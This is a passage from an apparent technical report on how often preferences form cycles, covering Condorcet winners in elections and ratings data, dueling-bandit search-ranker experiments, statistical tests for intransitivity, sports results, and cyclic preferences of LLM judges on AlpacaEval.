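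Suppose ten customers rank three soups. They split 5–5 between A and B, and both beat C. No soup beats both of the others, even though there is no cycle. A *strict* Condorcet winner, the kind meant elsewhere in this report, wins more than half the votes against every other option. A *weak* Condorcet winner needs only half the votes or more against each, so A and B both qualify.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2023) shows how much this can matter. Few of its "elections" involve people voting. In one dataset, the candidates are songs and each day's Spotify chart is a vote. In others, the candidates are Tour de France cyclists and each stage is a vote, or the candidates are cities and each quality-of-life measure is a vote. To make the datasets comparable, Boehmer and Schaar drew 500 contests from each dataset, each with 15 candidates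 and 30 votes.

| Data | Strict winner | Weak winner only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All contests** | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| **City rankings** | 37% | 28% | 35% |

More than half of the cases in the full collection that lack a strict winner are due to ties. These ties were possible only because Boehmer and Schaar chose an even number of votes.

The 37% for cities comes from a single table of 216 cities and 12 indicators. Each contest takes 15 of the cities and draws 30 votes from the 12 indicators with replacement, so the contests reuse the same indicators with different weights. The result is therefore much better evidence about that table than about how often rankings of cities in general would lack a winner.

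Still, there is good reason to expect more contests without a strict winner when the voters are criteria, such as measures used to rank cities. People who judge the same songs or candidates usually agree to some extent, but a city can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the datasets with the most similar votes, such as the daily music charts within a month, about 96% of contests have a strict winner.

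*Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking* (Subochev and Zakhlebin, 2014) treats eight measures of industrial performance as voters and countries as candidates. It gives four of the measures double weight and finds 638 cycles of three countries. These are a small share of all triples, since even a hundred countries form 161,700, but they rule out a ranking that agrees with every majority comparison.

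### Contests built from ratings

Ranked ballots are scarce, so researchers also turn ratings into rankings. Someone who gives three films five, three and one stars would presumably rank them in that order.

Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, built elections from about 100 million ratings that Netflix released for a competition. They divided the 17,770 films into ten random groups and searched each group for sets of three films that at least 350 users had rated without ties. Each of these users counted as a voter. This produced about 14 million three-film elections, and adding a fourth film to these sets produced another 11 million.

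Cycles through all four films occurred in 0.02% to 0.11% of the four-film contests, depending on the group. Three-film cycles that included the top film occurred in 0.08% to 0.26%. Even if no contest had both kinds, cycles left fewer than 0.4% of the contests in any group without a Condorcet winner. Cycles among lower-ranked films were a little more common, which Mattei and colleagues attribute to voters who can't distinguish between films they don't like, or don't care about them.

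The way the films were selected probably made cycles rarer. Mattei and colleagues acknowledge that by requiring strict orders, they kept only films that many people could tell apart. They report only that more than 80% of contests had a Condorcet winner, though their cycle counts suggest a much tighter lower bound.

Music ratings show a similar pattern with more options. Hansen's *The Random Pairs Voting Rule* uses Yahoo users' ratings of musical artists on a scale from 0 to 100 to build 61,566 contests between seven artists, each with at least 60,000 voters. Only 70 contests, or 0.11%, had no Condorcet winner. If voters ranked seven options at random, more than a third of contests would have none. However, all the contests draw on the 500 artists with the most ratings, so many must share artists, and they amount to far fewer than 61,566 independent tests.

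Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. About 1,730 respondents per election rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that ruled out a Condorcet winner, and only one of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to make the sample more representative. Among all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, they found five cycles (0.06%).

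To check how far these results depended on who happened to answer the survey, they also drew 10,000 new samples from each election's respondents. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no sample contained such a cycle. For Peru, before weighting, about 26% of samples contained one.

Draws may be a bigger issue than cycles here too. Barbaro and Kurella cite Desai and Kalandrakis, who studied 196 parliamentary elections and found no strict Condorcet winner in the vast majority, but at least one weak winner in every election.

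### What is lost in the conversion?

A ranking records which option somebody prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60 people give film A four stars and film B three, while the other 40 give A one star and B five. A beats B by 60 to 40, but B's average rating is 3.8 and A's is 2.8. Which film is better depends on whether the stars mean the same thing to different people. Converting the ratings to rankings avoids that question by discarding how much each person prefers one film to the other.

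Tied ratings are harder to deal with. Nearly 30% of the Yahoo ratings were 0 and about 24% were 90, so many users gave several artists the same score. Mattei and colleagues dropped any user whose ratings tied. Hansen counted a tie as no preference between the two options, as did Barbaro and Kurella. When Hansen tried breaking ties in favour of the artist with the lowest identification number, that artist almost always won under plurality voting. For Iceland's 2003 election, 11% of Barbaro and Kurella's new samples contained a cycle, but the share fell to 2% when they broke ties by adding a small random number to every rating.

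Some people didn't rate every party. Barbaro and Kurella also assumed that these people liked the unrated parties less than any they had rated. When they replaced each missing rating with the party's median rating instead, some elections had a different Condorcet winner, but cycles remained about as rare.

The ratings themselves are not especially stable. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014) describes a Finnish experiment in which people who had just given an idea one star gave the next idea one star 41% of the time and five stars 16% of the time. After a five-star rating, these figures were 22% and 39%. However, Barbaro and Kurella point to German data in which people both rated and ranked the parties, and the two orders matched very closely. The 2014 paper also reports Condorcet winners for 38 of the Finnish experiment's 41 topics.

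Ranked ballots and ratings both force each person's preferences into an order. They can reveal cycles that come from pooling people who disagree, like Condorcet's, but not cycles in one person's own choices between pairs. Tversky's participants would have looked consistent if he had asked them to rank the five gambles. The low rates from elections, films and music therefore don't show that direct comparisons by individual raters would produce cycles as rarely.

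### Are violations really frequent?

Public elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner, despite the common claim that real preferences frequently violate the Condorcet assumption. In Todd and Volić's data from the United States, Scotland and Australia, 16 of 1,936 elections (0.8%) had no Condorcet winner. The claim is fair for small online polls.

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up assumptions. Zoghi and colleagues say that search-ranking data often violate the assumption of a total order and strong transitivity, which is stronger than the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists.

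Older evidence also made cycles look more common. In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen reviewed 37 studies covering 265 elections, large and small, and counted 25 cycles, or 9.4%. That rate is probably too high, because elections with cycles make more interesting papers. Studies that include every election in a large collection avoid this problem. Barbaro and Kurella found only two likely cycles in the earlier literature on national elections, in the Danish election of 1994 and the US election of 2016.

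Close results make a cycle possible but are rarely enough to produce one. In Barbaro and Kurella's survey of the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks narrowly. It looks as if a slightly different sample could easily have produced a cycle, with GroenLinks ahead of the VVD and the VVD ahead of D66.

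But a cycle would require both results to flip, and only respondents who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third push both in the required direction. Someone who ranks GroenLinks first and the VVD last helps to flip one result but makes the other harder to flip. Only 50 of the 938 respondents had the ranking that helps to flip both, because it puts D66, the party in the middle, last. About 80% had single-peaked preferences.

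Black's guarantee applies only when that figure is 100%, which almost never happens in a large group. In the Netflix data, fewer than 0.05% of the three-film contests were strictly single-peaked. Cycles were still very rare, so a Condorcet winner can exist even when people don't judge everything on one scale. In practice, moderate agreement is usually enough if there are many voters.

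## What did tests on search rankings find?

Papers on dueling bandits often call the Condorcet assumption unrealistic. Most of the evidence for this comes from one series of experiments on search rankings, run from 2013 to 2015 with simulated users. In the 2013 experiment, almost every set of rankings had a Condorcet winner. In the 2015 experiments, the chance of a winner fell quickly as the sets grew, but these experiments used different data and a different assumption about how people click on search results.

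### How do you compare two search rankings?

A *ranker* takes a search query and puts documents in order. A search engine can test which of two rankers people prefer by merging their lists into one and recording which results users click. Researchers call this *interleaving*, and each merged list counts as one comparison.

Comparing dozens of rankers this way would take millions of searches, so most of the experiments simulate them:

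1. The researchers take a public dataset of queries and documents in which human judges have labelled how relevant each document is.
2. They turn each *feature* in the dataset into a ranker. A feature is a single measurement, such as PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it. The PageRank ranker puts the pages with the highest PageRank first.
3. They draw a random query and interleave the lists from two rankers.
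4. A *click model* decides which results the simulated user clicks, using probabilities that depend on the human labels.
5. The clicks determine which ranker wins. After thousands of repetitions, its share of wins is an estimate of the comparison probability.

These rankers are much cruder than a real search engine, which combines many features. A search company is more likely to choose between versions of a complete system, and cycles could be more or less common among those.

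### Six rankers and real users

The 2011 results that led Yue and Joachims to relax strong transitivity came from real users of a scientific archive's search engine. The table gives the probability that the ranker in each row beats the one in each column:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| **B** | | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| **C** | | | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
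| **D** | | | | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| **E** | | | | | 0.51 |

Ranker A beats all the others, so it is the Condorcet winner. Yue and Joachims also report a total order from A to F, although D and F are level to two decimal places.

Strong transitivity fails in 4 of the 20 triples (ABD, ACD, CDE and DEF), and all but ACD also violate moderate transitivity. The factor of γ = 1.5 that Yue and Joachims give covers only triples that include the best ranker. CDE would need a factor of 4, because C beats D and D beats E with probability 0.54 each, but C beats E with probability only 0.51.

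Yue and Joachims write that the results satisfy the stochastic triangle inequality, but three of the ten triples that include A violate it. For example, A beats C with probability 0.55 and C beats E with probability 0.51, so A should beat E with probability at most 0.56, but the actual figure is 0.61.

The table gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Even if its results are accurate, they cast doubt only on strong transitivity and the triangle inequality, not on the Condorcet assumption.

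### Almost always a winner in 2013

In 2013, Zoghi and colleagues built 64 rankers from the LETOR NP2004 dataset and simulated 4,000 comparisons for each of the 2,016 pairs. They then calculated how often a random set of these rankers would have a Condorcet winner. A ranker that beats N others is the Condorcet winner of any set made up of itself and some of those N, so they could count the sets without sampling them. For every set size from 1 to 64, more than 97% of sets had a Condorcet winner.

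The full set of 64 must also have had a Condorcet winner, because there is only one such set and its percentage can only be 0 or 100. That overall winner is also the Condorcet winner of any smaller set that includes it, and a random set of 32 includes it half the time. For more than 97% of all sets of 32 to have a Condorcet winner, at least 94% of those without the overall winner must have had one of their own.

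A total order was much rarer. Zoghi and colleagues estimated its probability from 100,000 random sets of rankers and found that the probability fell rapidly as the sets grew. A single cycle rules out a total order, even if it involves only the weakest rankers, and the number of triples that could form a cycle rises from 560 among 16 rankers to 41,664 among 64.

These results supported the Condorcet assumption, which is all that Zoghi and colleagues' own algorithm, RUCB, needs.

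### Far fewer winners in 2015

*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar test on MSLR, a Microsoft dataset with 136 features. The test used 400,000 simulated comparisons for each pair of rankers, about 3.7 billion in total, and 10,000 random sets of rankers of each size. This time the probability of a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the sets grew, and the full set had none.

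*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) reports the same rapid fall and calls the assumption "too unreliable to be practical". This adds little independent confirmation, because both tests used the same dataset, interleaving method and kind of simulated user. Masrour Zoghi, who led the 2013 study, also co-wrote the 2015 paper.

A few cycles near the top can leave many sets without a winner. Suppose the 136 rankers were in perfect order except that the best three formed a cycle. A random set would lack a Condorcet winner only if it included all three, which would happen for 0.1% of sets of 16, 12% of sets of 68, and always for the full set. Because the 10,000 sets of each size all draw on the same 136 rankers, they are not independent evidence about how common cycles are.

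### Did the simulated users decide the result?

The 2013 and 2015 tests differ in their datasets, rankers and number of comparisons, so it is hard to tell from them alone why the results changed. But Zoghi and colleagues also report in 2015 what happened when they used other click models on the same 136 rankers:

| Click model | Simulated user | Condorcet winner in the full set? |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | examines every document in the list | yes |
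| **Navigational** | wants one page that contains everything needed | yes |
| **Informational** | wants to learn about several sides of a topic, so tends to read on after finding a good document | no |

Here the rankers and documents are the same and only the simulated user's behaviour changes, so whether the full set had a Condorcet winner depended on the click model. The 2013 test, which produced the 97% figure, used the navigational model.

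Smaller sets can also lack a winner under the other two models, but if the full set has a winner, at least half of all sets of 68 must have one, because half of them include the overall winner. The probability that a set has a winner must also rise to 100% as the sets approach full size.

Zoghi and colleagues suggest that cycles appear because the informational user explores more of the list than the navigational user, and so is more likely to encounter the kind of non-transitivity found in dice. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perfect user examines the entire list and the full set still has a winner.

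Dudík and colleagues chose the informational model because they consider it more realistic than the perfect one. That seems fair for someone researching a broad topic, but people also use search engines to find one particular page. A real search engine serves both kinds of user, so its comparison probabilities would depend on the mix. The tests don't establish whether a mix would produce a Condorcet winner.

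### How strong are the cycles?

*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016) includes the comparison probabilities for five MSLR rankers that Zoghi and colleagues had deliberately chosen as an example without a Condorcet winner. Three of them beat the other two and form a cycle:

| Result | Probability | Margin, m |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranker 1 beats ranker 3** | 0.519 | 0.038 |
| **Ranker 3 beats ranker 2** | 0.519 | 0.038 |
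| **Ranker 2 beats ranker 1** | 0.516 | 0.032 |

These leads are only slightly larger than the largest one in Oakland's school board election, and about a tenth of those in Condorcet's example. With 400,000 comparisons per pair, the 95% margin of error on each probability is about 0.0015, so this cycle is a real feature of the simulation. With 4,000 comparisons per pair, as in the 2013 test, it would be about 0.015, nearly as large as the leads.

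A company that chose any of these three rankers would lose very little, because the ranker that beats its choice does so in less than 52% of comparisons. But this cycle is one chosen example, and others in the data could be stronger.

*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* also lists how many opponents each ranker beats in four larger sets from the same data. Two of these sets, one with 16 rankers and one with 32, have a Condorcet winner. In both, every ranker beats a different number of opponents. This is possible only if the rankers form a total order, in which the first beats all the others, the second beats all but the first, and so on.

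The other two sets have no Condorcet winner, but they are almost as orderly. In the set of 16, the top three rankers each beat 14 of their 15 opponents. They form the only cycle of three, and the other 13 rankers are in perfect order below them. In the set of 32, all the cycles involve only the top five.

Four sets is a small sample, and the selection left out rankers with nearly even matches, which probably removed some cycles. In these sets, when there is no Condorcet winner, there are a few close contenders at the top and a clear order below them. Which contender is best can depend on the definition of "best", since in the 2015 data the ranker with the most wins often isn't the one with the highest average probability of winning.

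### A test without clicks

In *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) also found no Condorcet winner in a version of the MSLR data, and they did not use a click model. For each comparison, they drew two documents and checked which one each ranker put higher. If the rankers disagreed, the one that matched the human relevance labels won. If they agreed, a coin flip decided the winner. On a second dataset, MQ2008, the 46 rankers did have a Condorcet winner.

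At first sight this suggests that the missing winner in MSLR has nothing to do with simulated clicks. But the rule that Jamieson and colleagues describe cannot produce a real cycle. When two rankers disagree about a pair of documents, one is right and the other is wrong. Agreements favour neither. One ranker's margin over another is therefore simply the difference between the shares of document pairs that they order correctly:

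m(i,j) = share correct for i − share correct for j.

If one ranker gets 60% of pairs right and another gets 55%, the first has a margin of 0.05 over the second, whichever pairs they get right. Each ranker therefore has a single score, and the ranker with the higher score always wins. The same holds if documents can tie, as long as a coin flip also decides comparisons in which neither ranker matches the labels.

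The lack of a winner must therefore be due to an exact tie, random error in the simulation or some detail that the description leaves out. Random error is quite plausible, because the top rankers were very close. Jamieson and colleagues removed one ranker from their later experiments partly because its average was so close to the best one's.

The MQ2008 result has the same problem. Jamieson and colleagues report that the Condorcet winner in MQ2008 had only the second-highest average probability of winning. Under their rule, it should also have the highest average, so the estimated probabilities must differ from those the rule implies. Their results are therefore weak evidence of real cycles in either dataset.

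### How the claim spread

The claim became broader as papers cited one another. In 2011, Yue and Joachims wrote that real preferences often violate strong transitivity. In 2013, Zoghi and colleagues wrote that real preferences often fail to form a total order, but they defended the Condorcet assumption. By 2015, *Copeland Dueling Bandits* and *Contextual Dueling Bandits* both said that problems without a Condorcet winner arise regularly in practice.

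They support this by citing *Relative confidence sampling for efficient on-line ranker evaluation* (2014), another paper led by Zoghi. According to Dudík and colleagues, the 2014 test also used simulated clicks, this time from the perfect model. "In practice" therefore meant real queries, documents and relevance labels, but simulated users.

Some later papers still assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation* (2016) uses an imaginary cycle of three rankers to explain why there might not be one, then assumes that there is. *MergeDTS* (2018), a method for comparing large numbers of rankers, also depends on a Condorcet winner, and *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (2021) presents the same method without dropping the assumption.

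## How can a real cycle be told apart from noise?

When items are close in quality, chance alone often produces a dataset in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if the underlying probabilities don't form a cycle. Ruling chance out can then take thousands of comparisons per pair. Statistical tests help, but many check whether a scoring model fits the data, and a model can fit badly even when there is no cycle.

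### How often does chance produce a cycle?

Suppose three soups are equally good and the cook holds one tasting for each pair. There are eight equally likely sets of results. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so the chance of a cycle is 25%. More tastings of each pair don't lower this chance, because each majority is still a coin flip. With 20 evenly matched items, there are 1,140 triples, of which about 285 will look cyclic.

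If the soups really differ, more data do help. Say that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with the same probability p, and let q be the chance that the majority in a sample favours the better soup. A false cycle appears if only the result for A against C is wrong, or if only that result is right. The chance of this is

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

| Comparisons of each pair | Chance of a false cycle, p = 0.52 | Chance of a false cycle, p = 0.60 |
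|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% |
| 101 | 23% | 2% |
| 1,001 | 9% | almost 0 |
| 10,001 | 0.003% | almost 0 |

Distinguishing a preference probability of 0.52 from 0.50 takes about 4,900 comparisons at 5% significance and 80% power. The test then has a 5% chance of a false positive when the true probability is 0.50, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is 0.52. A probability of 0.55 needs about 780 comparisons and 0.60 about 190, because halving the distance from 0.50 roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

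Confirming a cycle requires confirming all three of its leads. With 4,900 comparisons per pair, the chance of doing so is only about 51%. Raising it to 80% takes about 7,300 comparisons per pair, or 22,000 in total. The cycle among Microsoft's search rankers had leads of about this size. Simulated users can easily supply that many comparisons, but collecting them from human raters would be expensive.

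Adding items doesn't make up for having only one comparison of each pair. Suppose every match in one league is a coin flip, while in another each pair has a certain winner, chosen at random beforehand. After one match per pair, nobody could tell which league the results came from, even though the second has many real cycles and the first has none. Rastogi and colleagues prove a related result for their test of whether two datasets share the same probabilities. With one comparison per pair, no such test is reliable unless it assumes something about the probabilities. Assuming weak transitivity would be enough, but somebody looking for cycles can't assume it.

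### Splitting the data into scores and cycles

Counting cyclic triples ignores how lopsided each result is. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced HodgeRank in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. It uses these margins to split comparison data into a part that scores can explain and a part that runs in cycles.

One version starts by converting each probability to log-odds, Y(i,j) = log(p(i,j)/p(j,i)). In a Bradley–Terry model this is exactly the difference between two scores. HodgeRank then looks for the scores that come closest to the data, by minimizing

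Σ w(i,j) · (Y(i,j) − (s_i − s_j))²,

where w(i,j) is the number of comparisons of i and j. Whatever the scores leave unexplained is the cyclic part.

Suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for C over A, with equal numbers of comparisons:

| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **B over C** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **C over A** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

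Differences in score always add up to zero around a loop, because (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0. The log-odds in this example add up to 3, so no scores can reproduce them. The closest fit spreads the discrepancy evenly, leaving a residual of 1 on each edge. Subtracting this residual from the log-odds gives 1, 0 and −1, which match scores of 2/3 for A and −1/3 for both B and C. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, an item's score can be computed directly as the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of items, so A's is (2 + 0)/3.

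Jiang and colleagues use the size of the unexplained part to measure how far to trust the ranking. Where the inconsistencies occur also matters. Gourmets might not agree on any order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all might prefer the second group to the first. The ranking would then be unreliable for similar foods but reliable for very different ones.

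### A cyclic part without a cycle

In the worked example, the cyclic part is larger than the score part (its squares sum to 3, compared with 2), yet there is no cycle because C and A are evenly matched. The name "cyclic" can therefore mislead, since a large cyclic part does not imply a cycle.

Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, work out how large a cyclic part must be to produce a cycle. For three items whose scores are one apart, adding a cyclic part c to each edge gives log-odds of 1 + c for the top item over the middle one, 1 + c for the middle over the bottom, and 2 − c for the top over the bottom. If c is zero, the scores fit perfectly. Strong transitivity holds up to c = 0.5, and weak transitivity holds for any c below 2. The bottom item beats the top one only when c is above 2.

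The size of the cyclic part also depends on the scale. In the earlier canteen example, with probabilities of 0.9 for A over B and 0.6 for B over C, the Thurstone model gave about 0.94 for A over C. On the log-odds scale, the sum around the loop is 2.20 + 0.41 − 2.71, or about −0.1, so data that fit the Thurstone model perfectly still have a small cyclic part. The sum is zero if the cook converts the probabilities with the normal distribution instead. A real cycle has a cyclic part on both scales, because when each item beats the next, all three numbers are positive and can't sum to zero.

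More data will settle whether scores fit, but not always whether there is a cycle. With 100 tastings per pair in the worked example, the sum of 3 around the loop would have a standard error of about 0.43, so a test would almost certainly reject the Bradley–Terry model. But C would still have about a 50% chance of coming out ahead of A and completing a cycle, even after a million tastings.

### What do the tests test?

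Noise leaves some cyclic part in almost any dataset, so researchers need a threshold. A significance test sets one by rejecting a *null hypothesis* only if the data would be very unlikely if that hypothesis were true. Three recent papers use different null hypotheses: *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026), *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026), and *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024).

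| Test | Null hypothesis | Data | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toyoda** | weak transitivity fails | the same number of independent comparisons for every pair | weak transitivity holds |
| **Singh and Davidov** | differences between scores explain the average results | numerical results, such as winning margins in points | scores don't fit |
| **Makur and Singh** | the probabilities fit a Bradley–Terry model | wins and losses, with repeated comparisons and a well-connected set of pairs | Bradley–Terry doesn't fit |

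A rejection by any of these tests is not direct evidence of a cycle.

#### Confirming that there is no cycle

Researchers usually take weak transitivity as the null hypothesis, so when they fail to reject it, they may just have too little data. Toyoda reverses the test, so that rejecting the null gives evidence that weak transitivity holds.

For every triple, the test works out which results would have to move to an even split to make the triple cyclic. If one item won a share x of n comparisons, moving that result to an even split costs

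2n · (x · log(2x) + (1 − x) · log(2(1 − x))).

The test statistic measures how far the results for the triple closest to a cycle would have to move to form one. At the 5% significance level, the test confirms transitivity only if the statistic exceeds about 4.23. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 tastings to 40. Moving only the result between A and C would be enough to form a cycle, and the statistic is 4.03, so the test does not confirm transitivity. If A beat C by 61 to 39 instead, the statistic would be 4.88 and the test would confirm it.

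Close matches make this hard. In the most difficult case, C always beats A, and B is exactly even with both. Toyoda's definition lets an even match count in either direction, so weak transitivity fails because A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, but C beats A. Any lead for B over A, or for C over B, would remove the violation. In a large sample, chance produces at least one of these leads about three times in four, which makes the data look transitive. The threshold of 4.23 is high enough to keep false confirmations of transitivity to 5% even in this case.

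An earlier test by Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021) assumes that no match is close to even. In Toyoda's simulations of the difficult case, the earlier test's error rate rose with the sample size to far above 5%, while the error rate of Toyoda's test stayed near 5%. The earlier test was generally better at confirming an order when the stronger option in every pair won with probability 0.55, but Toyoda's test needed less data when that probability was 0.65.

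Every triple has to pass, so adding items makes transitivity harder to confirm but doesn't increase the risk of confirming it falsely. Toyoda reports only simulations, so the test hasn't yet shown whether any real dataset is transitive.

#### Testing whether scores fit

Singh and Davidov's basic statistic is the part of the results that HodgeRank's scores leave unexplained. It is the sum, over all compared pairs, of the squared gap between the average result and the difference in estimated scores, weighted by the pair's number of comparisons. They add a calculation of how large this sum should be if there is only noise.

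The new test makes much better use of the data than the classic test by Kendall and Smith (1940), which counts cyclic triples. In a simulation with 30 items, 10 comparisons per pair and a cyclic part in two overlapping triples, counting detected the cyclic part 8% of the time and the new test 82% of the time. The new test is designed for numerical results. Singh and Davidov adapt it to wins and losses but don't consider that version fully satisfactory.

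Makur and Singh work directly with wins and losses. They study the smallest departure from Bradley–Terry that the best possible test can reliably detect in the worst case (the "minimax" threshold). They measure the departure roughly as the typical gap between the true probabilities and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model. With n items and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest detectable departure is proportional to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling either n or k halves it.

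### What did the tests find in sports?

Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine National Basketball Association (NBA) seasons, from 2015–16 to 2024–25, excluding the pandemic season of 2019–20. It rejected the scoring model in every season, with p-values below 0.001 in eight of them and 0.045 in 2023–24. They present this as evidence of substantial intransitivity but acknowledge that a poor fit doesn't necessarily imply it. Injuries, trades and changes in form could also make results depart from one fixed score per team.

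To find the teams responsible, they looked for triples in which each team had won at least half its games against the next. They removed teams until no such triples were left and labelled the removed teams cyclic, which gave 12 of the 30 teams in 2023–24. This rule is far too loose. Teams from different conferences normally meet only twice a season, and three evenly matched teams that play each other twice will form such a triple 72% of the time. The labels also barely carried over from one season to the next. A team labelled cyclic had a 51% chance of getting the same label the following season, compared with 39% for the other teams.

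Singh and Davidov's modelling paper examines the English Premier League in 2022–23, using differences in expected goals, a measure of how good each team's scoring chances were. Each team plays every opponent once at home and once away, so home advantage should roughly cancel out. A model using scores alone again fitted badly (p < 0.001), but two matches per pair are too few to show with any confidence where the model fails. Of the 1,140 possible cyclic triples, the LASSO, a standard selection method, kept none, and the paper's own method kept three.

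By their estimates, only two of those three are cycles. In one, Chelsea is favoured over Liverpool, Liverpool over Manchester United, and Manchester United over Chelsea. The triple that isn't a cycle is Manchester City, Leeds and Leicester. City's score is 1.48 above Leicester's, and the cyclic part reduces City's advantage by only 1.07, so City is still the favourite against both.

Makur and Singh tested whether the Bradley–Terry model fits one-day international cricket results from 1999 to 2017, using the eight teams that had met most often. The test rejected the model for most of the periods they tried, which they attribute partly to home advantage. Home advantage alone can cause a rejection because their test treats home and away matches as different comparisons. If two equally good teams each win 60% of their home matches against each other, no fixed pair of scores can produce both results.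 But there is no cycle, and a model with a bonus for the home side would fit perfectly.

The model fitted data from 15 National Football League teams much better over short periods. It failed when the data went back many years, as one would expect when teams get better or worse over time.

As the NFL result illustrates, a single season has few matches per pair, but pooling seasons can itself produce a poor fit or, like any averaging over contexts, a cycle. Rastogi and colleagues' test can help decide whether pooling is reasonable. They found no significant change in teams' relative performance between two consecutive seasons in four European football leagues, though there may have been too little data to detect one. They also found that sushi preferences differed by age, gender and region, so a cycle in the pooled sushi data might come from mixing groups.

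### How do sparse data hide cycles?

A cycle of three items is visible only if the data include all three pairs. If researchers compare a random 10% of pairs, all three comparisons exist for only about 0.1% of triples. With 100 items, that is about 160 of the 161,700 triples.

If the compared pairs form no loops, a scoring model can always fit the data exactly. When the cook has compared A with B and B with C but not A with C, some set of scores matches both results, whatever customers would say about A and C. The same is true of a thousand items linked in a chain or a branching tree, and Singh and Davidov prove that their statistic is then always zero. A perfect fit to such data therefore can't show whether preferences are transitive.

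Longer loops can reveal inconsistency even when no three items have all been compared with each other. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with log-odds of 1, and the cook has not compared A with C or B with D. The best-fitting scores are all equal, which leaves the full log-odds of 1 unexplained in every comparison. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency *harmonic*. Singh and Davidov write that their tests can detect a poor fit only if the data contain a complete, inconsistent triple. That seems too strict, because their basic statistic would detect this loop. Still, the data don't show which triple is cyclic. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

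A test can also miss a small cycle when most of the other items are consistent. In Makur and Singh's measure, a fixed cycle among three items counts for less as the number of items grows, because it is averaged with all the pairs that fit. Going from 30 items to 120 halves the smallest departure that their test can reliably detect, but it cuts the cycle's contribution to a quarter. Singh and Davidov reach a similar conclusion about their test on large sets, and they suggest concentrating on a few items that researchers already suspect of forming a cycle. Choosing those items from the same data would again risk finding false cycles by searching.

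If a preference dataset for language models contains only two answers to each prompt, it can't reveal a cycle among answers to the same prompt, because a cycle needs at least three answers. Adding more prompts doesn't change this.

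## Do human raters and AI judges give cyclic preferences over model answers?

Judge models sometimes prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the best measurements, average rates range from 0.2% to 4% of triples, and cycles are most common when the answers are about equally good. Evidence about people is much scarcer, because very few studies have asked raters to compare every pair among three or more answers to the same prompt. Votes on public leaderboards contain cycles between models, but some of these have margins so small that they could be due to chance.

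### Two judges on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions, including coding problems and requests for information, that developers use to compare language models. A judge model compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and the win rate against this baseline determines the ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges' preferences are transitive enough for this ranking method, using answers from 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges.

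For each pair of answers, Xu and colleagues recorded the probability that the judge gave each choice. Judge models often show *position bias*, favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The researchers therefore ran every comparison twice in each order and averaged the four results.

Their "hard" measure is the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models' answers break transitivity. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie. Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible combinations. Fourteen of these break transitivity, but only two are cycles. The other 12 include cases such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C, which is what one would expect from a judge that can't see small differences. Xu and colleagues also report results without the range for ties, which leaves almost nothing but cycles:

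| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C** | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| **A far ahead of B, B close to C** | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| **A close to B, B far ahead of C** | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| **All three close** | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

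A judge that flipped coins would produce cycles 25% of the time, so even 2.9% is low.

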